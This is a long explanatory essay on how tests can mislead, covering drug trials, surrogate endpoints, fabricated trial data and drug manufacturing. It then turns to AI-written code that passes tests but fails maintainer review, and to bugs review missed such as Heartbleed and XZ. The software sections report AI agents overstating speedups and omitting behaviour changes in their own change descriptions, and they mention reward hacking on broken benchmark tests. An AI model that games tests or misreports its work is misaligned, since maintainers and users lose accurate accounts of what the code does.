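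A second trial, the Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET), gave beta-carotene and vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. *Risk factors for lung cancer and for intervention effects in CARET* (1996) reports that the investigators stopped the trial 21 months early, with 28% more lung cancers and 17% more deaths in the treated group. CARET was blinded and had a committee to review each reported cancer, an analysis fixed in advance and a formal stopping rule. Without these precautions, believers in the supplement could have blamed the method for the unwelcome result.

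*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covers 3,017 articles on randomised trials, most of them from 2003 to 2017. It reports 396 "medical reversals", established practices that turn out to be no better than doing less or than an older treatment. In one reversal, people in a weight-loss programme who wore an activity tracker lost 3.5 kg over two years, while those who recorded their own activity on a website lost 5.9 kg.

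Since 1,373 of the articles concerned new practices, only 1,644 tested something doctors already did, and about 24% of those ended in a reversal. That share can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt and editors of leading journals like surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked the reversals against systematic reviews, which combine the available studies on a question, and the reviews confirmed 53% of them. For most of the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or nobody had written one. Even so, doctors had come to trust hundreds of practices through reasoning, experience or weaker studies, and those practices failed when researchers compared outcomes.

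### When a trial measures the wrong thing

Before CAST, smaller trials had correctly shown that encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats. Extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Because they predicted death in untreated patients, it was natural to infer that suppressing them would reduce deaths, but that inference fails if the drug also affects survival in some other way. A surrogate is reliable only when the treatment's effect on it captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, including harms.

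An earlier trial of a related drug, lorcainide, shows that a surrogate can mislead even when researchers know about the deaths. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that researchers gave lorcainide to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Six weeks later, they recorded severe arrhythmias in 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for testing and in 13 of the 34 on placebo. By then, 9 patients on lorcainide and 1 on placebo had died. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent" and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

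The week-six figures left out patients who had died or dropped out of the study, so some of lorcainide's apparent success may have come from losing the patients with the worst hearts. Comparing deaths among all patients, in the groups they were originally assigned to, avoids this problem. The team ran the trial in 1980 but published it only in 1993, as an example of publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome or unexciting results to go unpublished. The result of nine deaths against one could have warned the doctors who were by then prescribing similar drugs.

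Regulators still accept surrogates because outcomes can take years to appear. A scan shows within months whether a tumour has shrunk, and patients with a fatal disease may not live to see the end of a survival trial. Some surrogates have also proved sound. Drugs that lower the amount of HIV in the blood, for example, keep patients alive. In the United States, the FDA's "accelerated approval" lets companies sell a drug for a serious condition on surrogate evidence while they run further trials to confirm the benefit.

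Some drugs approved on surrogate evidence later fail to show a benefit to patients. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes how the FDA approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer in 2008, after studies showed a modest effect on tumour growth. A later trial failed to show that women on the drug lived longer, and they risked life-threatening side effects, so the agency revoked the breast cancer approval in 2011. That same year, the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, also on surrogate evidence. Makena stayed on the market until 2023, when the FDA withdrew its approval because a confirmatory trial had found no meaningful benefit.

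*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed all 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, 33 had moved to traditional approval, 11 had left the market for their original use and 8 had done neither. Mooghali and colleagues caution that many cancer drugs lack a confirmed benefit even after they move to traditional approval. The FDA had also taken at least one new safety action on 36 of the drugs (69%). Most of these actions added warnings to the label, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs with traditional approval, so it can't show how much of the safety action is due to approval based on surrogate endpoints rather than to the toxicity of cancer drugs in general.

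### Harms that appear late, or that people recognise late

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, one involved in inflammation and one that helps protect the stomach lining. Vioxx blocked mainly the first, so it was expected to relieve pain with fewer ulcers. The FDA approved it in May 1999, when studies had shown no significant risk to the heart.

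Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, described in *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. Among 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, those on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and gut problems as those on naproxen, but more heart attacks. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The investigators suggested that naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does. That was a reasonable hypothesis about mechanism, and it allowed people to discount a bad outcome in a large randomised trial.

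The answer came from a trial designed to find out whether Vioxx prevents growths in the bowel, which compared the drug with a placebo in 2,586 patients. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a blood clot, against 26 on placebo. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because nobody in the control group was taking it. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. By then more than 84 million people had used it, by the company's estimate, and 2 million were still taking it (Connecticut Public, 2004).

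The rates were 1.50 events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo, or one additional event for about every 140 people who took the drug for a year. If the same difference held for the 2 million people then taking Vioxx, they would have had about 14,000 additional events a year. This estimate is rough because most of them were unlike the trial's patients, but it shows how an effect too small for a doctor to notice can harm thousands of people when millions take the drug.

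Vioxx is the usual example of a harm that appears late, but the harm may have begun early enough for shorter trials to have had some chance of detecting it. Bresalier and colleagues found similar event rates in the Vioxx and placebo groups for the first 18 months. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), a final analysis of the same trial, followed patients after they had stopped treatment. It counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and certain deaths in the Vioxx group and 34 in the placebo group. The relative risk did not change substantially over time, and the researchers considered the data compatible with an early increase.

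Jüni and colleagues pooled the randomised trials of Vioxx soon after its withdrawal. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* reports that they found 52 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 12 in the control groups, with no sign that the length of the trial made much difference. The raw numbers exaggerate the gap, since more patients took Vioxx than the alternatives. The researchers also added up the trials in the order in which results became available, and found that the excess was already statistically clear by the end of 2000, nearly four years before Merck withdrew the drug. It therefore seems likely that much of the delay came from how people interpreted the evidence rather than from how slowly the drug caused harm.

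Some harms do escape every trial before approval, because they are too rare to turn up among a few thousand patients or take longer than the trial lasts. The number of safety problems that regulators act on after approval gives a rough idea of how often this happens. As Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports, Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, there were 123 safety events, which affected 32% of the medicines:

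- 3 withdrawals from the market
- 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind of warning on an American drug label
- 59 safety communications to doctors and the public

Half of the affected medicines had gone at least 4.2 years before the first event.

In a newer, larger study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues examined 560 medicines approved from 2001 to 2019 and found that the FDA had taken safety action on 130 (23%). The share is lower than in the earlier study, but some of these medicines had been on the market for only five years.

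Doernberg and colleagues examined the effect of a 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's powers to monitor medicines after approval. The agency acted within five years on 20.7% of medicines approved before the law took effect and on 14.4% of those approved after, a difference that could be due to chance. Those actions came sooner under the new law, after a median of 1.8 years instead of 3.1.

These figures are not error rates. A new boxed warning may mean that the regulator should have rejected the drug, but more often it means that the drug is worth having and doctors have learned to use it more carefully. Withdrawals are closer to false acceptances, and only three of Downing's 222 medicines were withdrawn. That count probably understates the mistakes, since it leaves out drugs that are safe enough but don't help anyone.

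### Patients unlike those in the trial

Researchers choose participants who are likely to tolerate the treatment and complete the trial. Doctors then prescribe the drug to people the researchers would have turned away. This difference between the cases in testing and the cases in use is called distribution shift.

In 1999 a randomised trial found that spironolactone, an old and cheap drug, reduced deaths among people with severe heart failure by 30%. The drug makes the body retain potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart. The researchers therefore excluded patients with high potassium levels or badly impaired kidneys and tested everyone's blood regularly, and few participants were harmed.

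Juurlink and colleagues (2004) studied older patients in Ontario, Canada, who had been in hospital with heart failure and were taking another common heart drug that, like spironolactone, raises potassium. Spironolactone prescriptions in this group roughly quadrupled soon after the trial came out. Between 1994 and 2001, admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000 patients, and deaths linked to it rose from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000. Deaths from all causes did not fall significantly. The original trial was sound, but many of the new patients were older or had weaker kidneys than its participants, and their doctors did not always monitor them as closely.

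It can be just as hard to tell whether a harmful result applies to other people. Both beta-carotene trials that found more lung cancer had enrolled people at high risk, mostly smokers. A third trial gave beta-carotene or a placebo to 22,071 American doctors, few of whom smoked, and found 82 lung cancers in the beta-carotene group and 88 in the placebo group. Beta-carotene may harm only smokers, but this trial had too few cases to rule out an 18% increase like the one in Finland.

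Doctors still use flecainide, one of the drugs tested in CAST, for other rhythm problems in people with otherwise healthy hearts. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that cardiologists have applied CAST too widely. The trial enrolled people who had recently had heart attacks, but doctors then avoided the drug in patients with thickened heart muscle and other conditions that CAST never studied. Although the review does not establish that flecainide is safe for those patients, it does show that a decision to withhold a treatment can also rest on an untested assumption about which patients a trial's result applies to.

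### When the data are false

Everything so far assumes that the patients existed and that the researchers recorded what happened to them. A reader of a published trial usually can't check this, because the article contains only summaries such as averages and percentages.

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) examines all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal, obtained the individual patient data behind the summaries, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough that a journal would have had to retract it.

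| What Carlisle could read | Trials | With false data | "Zombies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |

People who invent data find it hard to imitate the irregularity of real measurements. Carlisle coloured the cells of each spreadsheet by value, sorted the rows in different ways and looked for repeated sequences of numbers. In one trial, which the journal had already published, he found copied blocks of data only when he sorted 536 patients by age, height and weight. In another, he noticed repeated sequences at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made the numbers up.

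Summaries rarely contain enough detail for this. One exception was a trial that reported 32 percentages, all of which came from even numbers of patients. Carlisle also used a statistical test on the summaries to check whether the groups were more alike or more different at the start than random assignment would normally make them. The test did not flag 84% of the trials in which he found false data.

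Carlisle did not choose at random which spreadsheets to request, so the comparison between 44% and 2% needs some care. At first he asked only when something looked suspicious. From early 2019 the journal routinely requested them for trials from seven countries that submitted many, including China, Egypt, India and Japan. More than 40% of the 137 trials whose spreadsheets he received after that change still contained false data, which makes the result more convincing. But the figure comes mostly from those countries and from one journal, so it isn't a rate for medical research in general.

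Carlisle was also the only judge, and he knew who the authors were. He admits he was quicker to condemn a trial if its authors had submitted a bad one before. He counted wrong calculations and honest errors as "false data", along with fabrication, and the journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected small mistakes. But he sometimes found problems only on a second or third reading, so he must have missed others.

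Even a much lower rate would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on published trials. Journals rejected many of these papers, but about a third of the trials with false data were later published. Drug regulators are better protected, because the FDA normally receives the individual patient data for a new drug and can inspect the hospitals that ran the trial. Regulators can approve a drug based on outcomes, without understanding how it works, only if someone checks that the outcomes are real.

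### Why regulators inspect the factory as well

A trial tests particular batches of a drug, and its result applies to later batches only if they are the same. Testing 100 tablets from each batch, as in the FDA's example, can easily miss a difference. If one tablet in 200 has the wrong dose, a random sample of 100 will contain no faulty tablets about 61% of the time. A test can also miss a fault that is present in the sample. In 2007 and 2008, contaminated batches of the blood thinner heparin passed the standard tests because those tests did not distinguish the contaminant from heparin.

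Manufacturers and regulators sum up this lesson by saying that quality has to be built into a product, because testing can't add it. American officials applied this principle more strictly in the 1970s, after sterility problems with intravenous fluids. A factory can't open every bottle to check for bacteria, but it can show that its sterilising process kills bacteria throughout every load and that each load went through that process.

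This is called process validation. In its 2011 guidance on the subject, the FDA divides it into three stages. Take a tablet that contains a small amount of a strong drug in a large amount of filler:

1. In process design, the company learns which conditions affect the result. Its chemists might find that 12 to 18 minutes of mixing spreads the drug evenly, that a shorter time leaves clumps and that a longer one lets the powders separate again.
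2. In process qualification, the company shows that the real factory can do what the laboratory did. Engineers check the mixer and its instruments. Then the ordinary staff make several full-size batches, and the company takes far more samples than usual, from every part of the mixer.
3. In continued verification, the company records the conditions and results of every batch for as long as it makes the drug. If the dose starts to drift, staff can look for the cause while the tablets still meet the specification.

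Validation still relies on testing, since each stage depends on measurements, but it makes the results better evidence about untested tablets. When a company understands its process and has kept it within known limits, 100 good tablets are evidence about the rest of the batch, because the same controlled process made them all. Without that knowledge, the results are mainly evidence about the 100 tablets tested.

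Inspectors who check a company's manufacturing process, like readers of a published trial, depend heavily on the company's own records. In 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian generic drug maker, pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA, in a case that cost it $500 million. Tests on the finished product remain useful partly because an outsider can repeat them without the company's help.

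### Does it matter why a treatment works?

Regulators want to understand how a factory makes a drug, but they will approve the drug without understanding how it works. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether that is wise.

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that a causal claim in medicine normally needs both evidence that the treatment makes a difference, such as better survival in the treated group, and evidence of a mechanism that could produce that difference. They argued that both are needed because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation can be due to coincidence or a third factor, and a plausible mechanism makes this less likely. Evidence of a mechanism alone doesn't establish an overall effect, because another process in the body may cancel it out.

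A trial published in 2001 supports their case. Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients hospitalised with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, divided them at random and had someone pray for one group in 2000, years after they had all gone home or died. That group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. He published this in the *BMJ*'s light-hearted Christmas issue. Hardly anyone concluded that prayer works backwards in time, and the sensible reason for dismissing the result is that no known mechanism could produce it.

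Defenders of evidence-based medicine, the movement that ranks randomised trials above expert reasoning, reply with cases like CAST. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes how the philosopher Jeremy Howick uses CAST to argue that statistical evidence guides treatment better than mechanistic evidence. The drugs acted on a plausible mechanism but still killed people. The body has so many interacting parts that understanding one pathway correctly does little to predict a treatment's net effect. Many treatments also worked long before anyone could explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and a rule that required the explanation first would have needlessly left patients in pain.

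Supporters of Russo and Williamson answer that the mechanism requirement calls only for evidence that some mechanism exists, not a full description of it. Aspirin would have passed, since it was already plausible that a swallowed chemical could affect the body. This makes the requirement easier to accept, but also weaker. If a well-run trial of an ordinary pill already provides most of the evidence that a mechanism exists, the mechanism requirement will seldom change a decision.

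Bennett Holman argues that CAST can't settle whether statistics or mechanisms are the better guide. In his view, the usual story leaves out the drug industry's financial interests, and the episode is a case of massive sponsorship bias, in which those interests distorted the evidence that doctors relied on. That is a fair objection to treating CAST as a straightforward test of the two methods. But doctors have to make decisions while companies sponsor research, and under those conditions it took a randomised trial that counted deaths to expose the error.

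Both sides have good examples because they are mostly answering different questions. When the question is whether to accept a new treatment, a mechanism is a poor substitute for measured outcomes, as the harm to patients in CAST and to the Finnish smokers showed. Surrogate endpoints are risky for the same reason, because accepting one means trusting a theory about how it leads to the outcome. When the question is whether a trial's result will hold for a different patient, there may be no measured outcomes, and the mechanism is often the best guide available. Doctors in Ontario could not learn from the spironolactone trial what the drug would do to people the trial had excluded. But anyone who knew that the drug makes the body retain potassium, and that failing kidneys can't get rid of it, had good reason to test those patients' blood.

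## How much of what passes software tests would fail code review?

In the most direct comparison so far, maintainers of three software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests. That figure needs some interpretation, because the maintainers also rejected a third of the human-written changes and the AI models are now old.

### What tests check and what reviewers read for

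A developer who fixes a bug normally adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, then reruns the older tests to make sure nothing else broke. A suite of such tests can run thousands of cases in minutes, but it covers only situations that somebody thought of.

A reviewer can reason about what the tests don't check. A reviewer who sees a division asks what happens when the divisor is zero, even if no test tries it. Someone who knows the project may remember that another part of the program relies on the changed function. Reviewers also look for security holes, which ordinary tests rarely reveal because a program with a hole usually works correctly for honest users. They also consider whether the next developer will understand the code, although its clarity doesn't affect how the program behaves today.

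One example comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition built with the maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes a project accepts. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to write one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, the model Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer considered this a reason to reject the change, and no test of the program's current output could have found it.

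### METR's blinded comparison

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the comparison in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, an AI agent gets a description and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and automated tests check whether the agent's solution works.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) covering 95 of the problems. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. Five models had written the changes: Claude 3.5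 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. METR did not tell them which changes came from people and which from machines. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human solutions. METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models' adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points.

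The adjustment is rough because it depends on only 47 human solutions. With so few, the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score for the model in the example above could be as high as 62% or as low as 42%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Maintainers may have rejected code that their own project had once accepted because standards had changed, or because one maintainer disliked what another had approved. Many of the objections were probably small, since the reviewers judged about 85% of the human solutions to be at least 80% of the way to acceptance. When METR counted any change that far along as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so objections to final details do not explain the gap.

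METR sorted the rejections by seriousness. Some changes worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others solved the problem but broke something else. The worst did not properly solve the problem, even though they had passed tests written to check that they did. The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes failed to solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in that respect.

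METR draws cautious conclusions from this result because each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, while a human developer would normally revise the work and submit it again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human solutions. METR also favoured the agents in one respect by asking reviewers not to object if a change came without its own tests.

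The gap also seemed to widen by 9.6 percentage points a year, but that estimate has a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

### Newer models

The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025, and test scores have risen much higher since then. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95% on SWE-bench Verified. A score that high leaves little room to distinguish between models on the benchmark, and we cannot infer from it what maintainers would think of the code.

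FrontierCode tries to measure that. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 original tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what they would require before accepting a solution. A solution that misses any requirement marked as a "blocker" scores zero, and the other requirements add to or subtract from its score. Lu and colleagues automated several checks that reviewers usually make. One limits which files the agent may change, and another runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code to confirm that they fail. A language model grades qualities such as readability.

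In June 2026, the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 53.3% on a revised version of the benchmark. Cognition then introduced larger tasks with stricter requirements, on which Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and Astra 42.8%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the revised version, a run also scores zero if the agent unfairly used the internet, for instance by looking up a source containing the solution.

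A FrontierCode solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so a score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of the solutions cleared the blockers, and perhaps many more. The tasks are also hard, and some solutions fail because they don't work, which ordinary tests would have caught. The scores therefore don't measure what share of test-passing changes a maintainer would reject. Cognition also sells its own coding agent, and a rubric graded partly by a language model is a less direct measure than review by METR's maintainers.

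Most likely, current models are much better at writing code that maintainers would accept but still fall short on large tasks. METR's figure of "half" should not be applied to them. Finding the current figure would take another blinded review, using changes written by these models.

### When the tests reject good work

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. Suppose a task requires a program to reject negative numbers, and the hidden test checks for the exact message "value must be positive". A program that rejects them with the message "negative values not allowed" fails the test even though it meets the requirement.

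OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigators working with AI agents then judged 200 of those to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

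Some of these tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. In other tasks the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers thought this was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI-assisted investigators put the figure at 4.1%, which suggests that missing tests are harder to notice than unreasonable ones.

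Meanwhile, the best models' pass rate on this benchmark had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It might have guessed well, faced tests that checked too little, or remembered the published solutions. An agent that learns to exploit such faults for a higher score is reward hacking.

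OpenAI had earlier concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave a meaningful signal either, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. This probably doesn't undermine METR's study much, because its main result concerns changes that passed the tests, and maintainers' objections to those don't depend on how well the tests were written. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, and checked this with the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one of those problems, though with so few problems the true rate could be nearly 20%.

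### Faster code that wasn't faster

Changes meant to speed up a program are an especially clear example of the limits of tests. Such a change should leave the program's answers the same, so tests of those answers should pass both before and after it. They can show that the change broke nothing, but not that it made the program faster.

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 changes that six coding agents had made to speed up public projects. Only 11% came with a speed test or benchmark. They chose 30 changes that maintainers had merged, or accepted into the program, and ran the old and new versions repeatedly on three sizes of input. Eighteen delivered a real improvement, three improved speed less than the agent had claimed, six made no significant difference and three made the program slower.

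The tests that came with the changes would rarely have revealed this. Those tests could run on the old code in 28 cases, and they passed in 17 of them. One agent added a test that required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old version took about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

Fourteen of the 30 changes also altered the program's behavior on inputs that no test covered, and the agents' descriptions did not mention this. In one project, a faster search could no longer find an entry if someone had added the entries in descending order. In another, a tool for blocking users who send too many requests let a blocked user back in once more than 1,024 users were active. A reviewer who thought about unusual inputs might have caught either problem.

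These proportions may be higher than usual. Qi and colleagues picked changes that were easy to rerun, which favours small ones, and small improvements in speed can easily disappear when measured carefully. But all 30 changes were already part of real programs, so a maintainer's acceptance had not ensured that a change worked.

### Does anyone read the changes?

Acceptance may not even mean that someone read the change. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 717 agent-written changes that had at least one human comment. Of the 364 that maintainers accepted, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had requested or made a revision. Some of those changes presumably needed no revision, and a reviewer can read code carefully without leaving a trace. In the projects that accepted nearly every agent's work, though, Qi and colleagues found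 that 97% of the merged speed improvements by OpenAI's Codex agent had received no review from anyone but the person who submitted them.

Rejections are hard to interpret too. Only 35.7% of the rejected changes that Peralta and colleagues examined had clearly failed on their merits. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, and the researchers found no reason for the other 33.1%.

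In one project, the same edit had opposite outcomes. The agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some text. An automated review appeared two minutes later, but nobody approved the request, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and a colleague approved the change within seven minutes. METR's blinding matters because, in ordinary practice, decisions about code depend partly on who submitted it.

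Developers say they hold AI-written code to a higher standard. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human and AI-written changes. Of the respondents, 61.1% wanted more evidence for AI-written changes. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. More than half said they would be satisfied with an AI-written change once they had thought through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human work. They put less weight on test coverage for AI-written changes and worried more often about who would be responsible for the code afterwards.

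*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that reviewers left 1.44 comments per thousand lines of AI-written changes in June 2026, which is 36% of the rate for changes without AI in early 2024. The rate for changes without AI had also fallen, to 46% of its early 2024 level, so reviewers seem to be commenting less on everything. Better code could explain some of the decline, but it is at least as plausible that the same number of reviewers have more code to read.

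A stricter attitude may not help much when the code is complicated. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labeled as either human or AI. The label made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complicated.

### What reviewers have found since 1976

Formal code review began at IBM. In *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976), Michael Fagan described a meeting of about four people, including the programmer, a tester and a trained moderator. They studied the material beforehand, then went through it together for no more than two hours while one of them explained the code aloud. They were there to find errors, not to discuss how to fix them. The programmer made the corrections later and the moderator checked them.

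In one of Fagan's cases, an insurance program of about 4,400 statements, inspections found 82% of the errors discovered during development. That is impressive for a method that never runs the program, but the figure comes from one small project. The true share was probably lower, because nobody could count the errors that both the inspectors and the later tests missed.

Few teams hold such meetings now. A reviewer usually reads a change alone and leaves comments. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), classified 759 defects found in industrial and student reviews. About 75% were problems such as confusing names, poor structure and missing explanations, which don't affect the program's visible behavior but make later changes harder. In Bacchelli and Bird's study of reviews at Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern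 Code Review* (2013), developers named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect.

Reviewers and tests find largely different problems, which helps explain how so much code can pass tests and fail review. It also means review is a poor substitute for testing. Reviewers are particularly weak at finding security flaws. Edmundson and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers did not reliably do better.

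### Heartbleed, XZ and PHP

Heartbleed is the best-known bug that code review missed. It was in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. OpenSSL's heartbeat feature lets one computer check that its connection to another is still open by sending a short message, which the receiver sends back. The sender also states the message's length. If it sends "bird" and states a length of 4, the receiver returns those four letters.

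OpenSSL never checked whether the stated length was correct. A visitor could send "bird" and state a length of 64,000, and the server would return the four letters followed by nearly 64,000 characters of whatever was next to them in its memory. That memory could include passwords or the secret key that protected the whole site. The fix simply compared the stated length with the real one.

A doctoral student wrote OpenSSL's heartbeat feature, and a member of the OpenSSL team reviewed it before adding it to the library, but neither noticed the missing check. Normal use didn't reveal the bug because well-formed heartbeat messages worked correctly. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and the public learned of the bug in April 2014, when about half a million secure websites were vulnerable. A Google engineer had found it by reading the code, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon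 had found it independently with a testing tool that sends irregular messages. Either code review or testing could therefore expose the bug if someone did it with an attacker in mind.

The XZ backdoor was deliberate. XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing data, and on some versions of Linux the program that handles remote logins loads part of it. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for about two years and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, this person released versions with a hidden entrance that would have let anyone with the right secret key run commands on an affected machine.

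Reading the project's public code would probably not have revealed the attack. The attacker hid the harmful code in files that looked like damaged test samples, and the instruction that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, not in the code reviewers see. The project had in any case given the attacker authority to approve changes.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the affected versions had reached most stable Linux systems. Most people would have ignored such a small delay, and it revealed the backdoor only because Freund investigated its cause.

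AI models may make that kind of close reading much less work. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google. PHP's code is public, so any developer could have looked for them earlier.

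An ordinary code reviewer has one change to consider and a queue of others waiting, while an auditor can search a whole program for a single kind of weakness, but attackers can run the same search. Word of the PHP flaws leaked early, and organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

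### Should regulators certify the process or the product?

A regulator has to decide whether software in a pacemaker or a nuclear plant is acceptable before anyone relies on it. Many certification schemes concentrate on how the developer worked, including whether it wrote down requirements, reviewed designs, planned tests and kept records of all this. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010) argue in *On Software Certification* that this emphasis is wrong.

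Some critics of software certification compare it with the certification of baby walkers. To certify a baby walker, a regulator checks the materials and measures how much force it takes to tip the walker over, but doesn't review the minutes of the manufacturer's design meetings. The critics find it strange that regulators test a baby walker against a standard written for baby walkers, but assess a pacemaker's software mainly against general rules for developing software.

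Wassyng and colleagues mainly argue that a good process can't prove a particular program is safe. Suppose that 99 of every 100 programs from a careful company are safe. That record gives a customer some confidence in the company's programs generally, but it doesn't help anyone find the unsafe one. They compare certification by process to trying someone for murder on "circumstantial evidence" alone.

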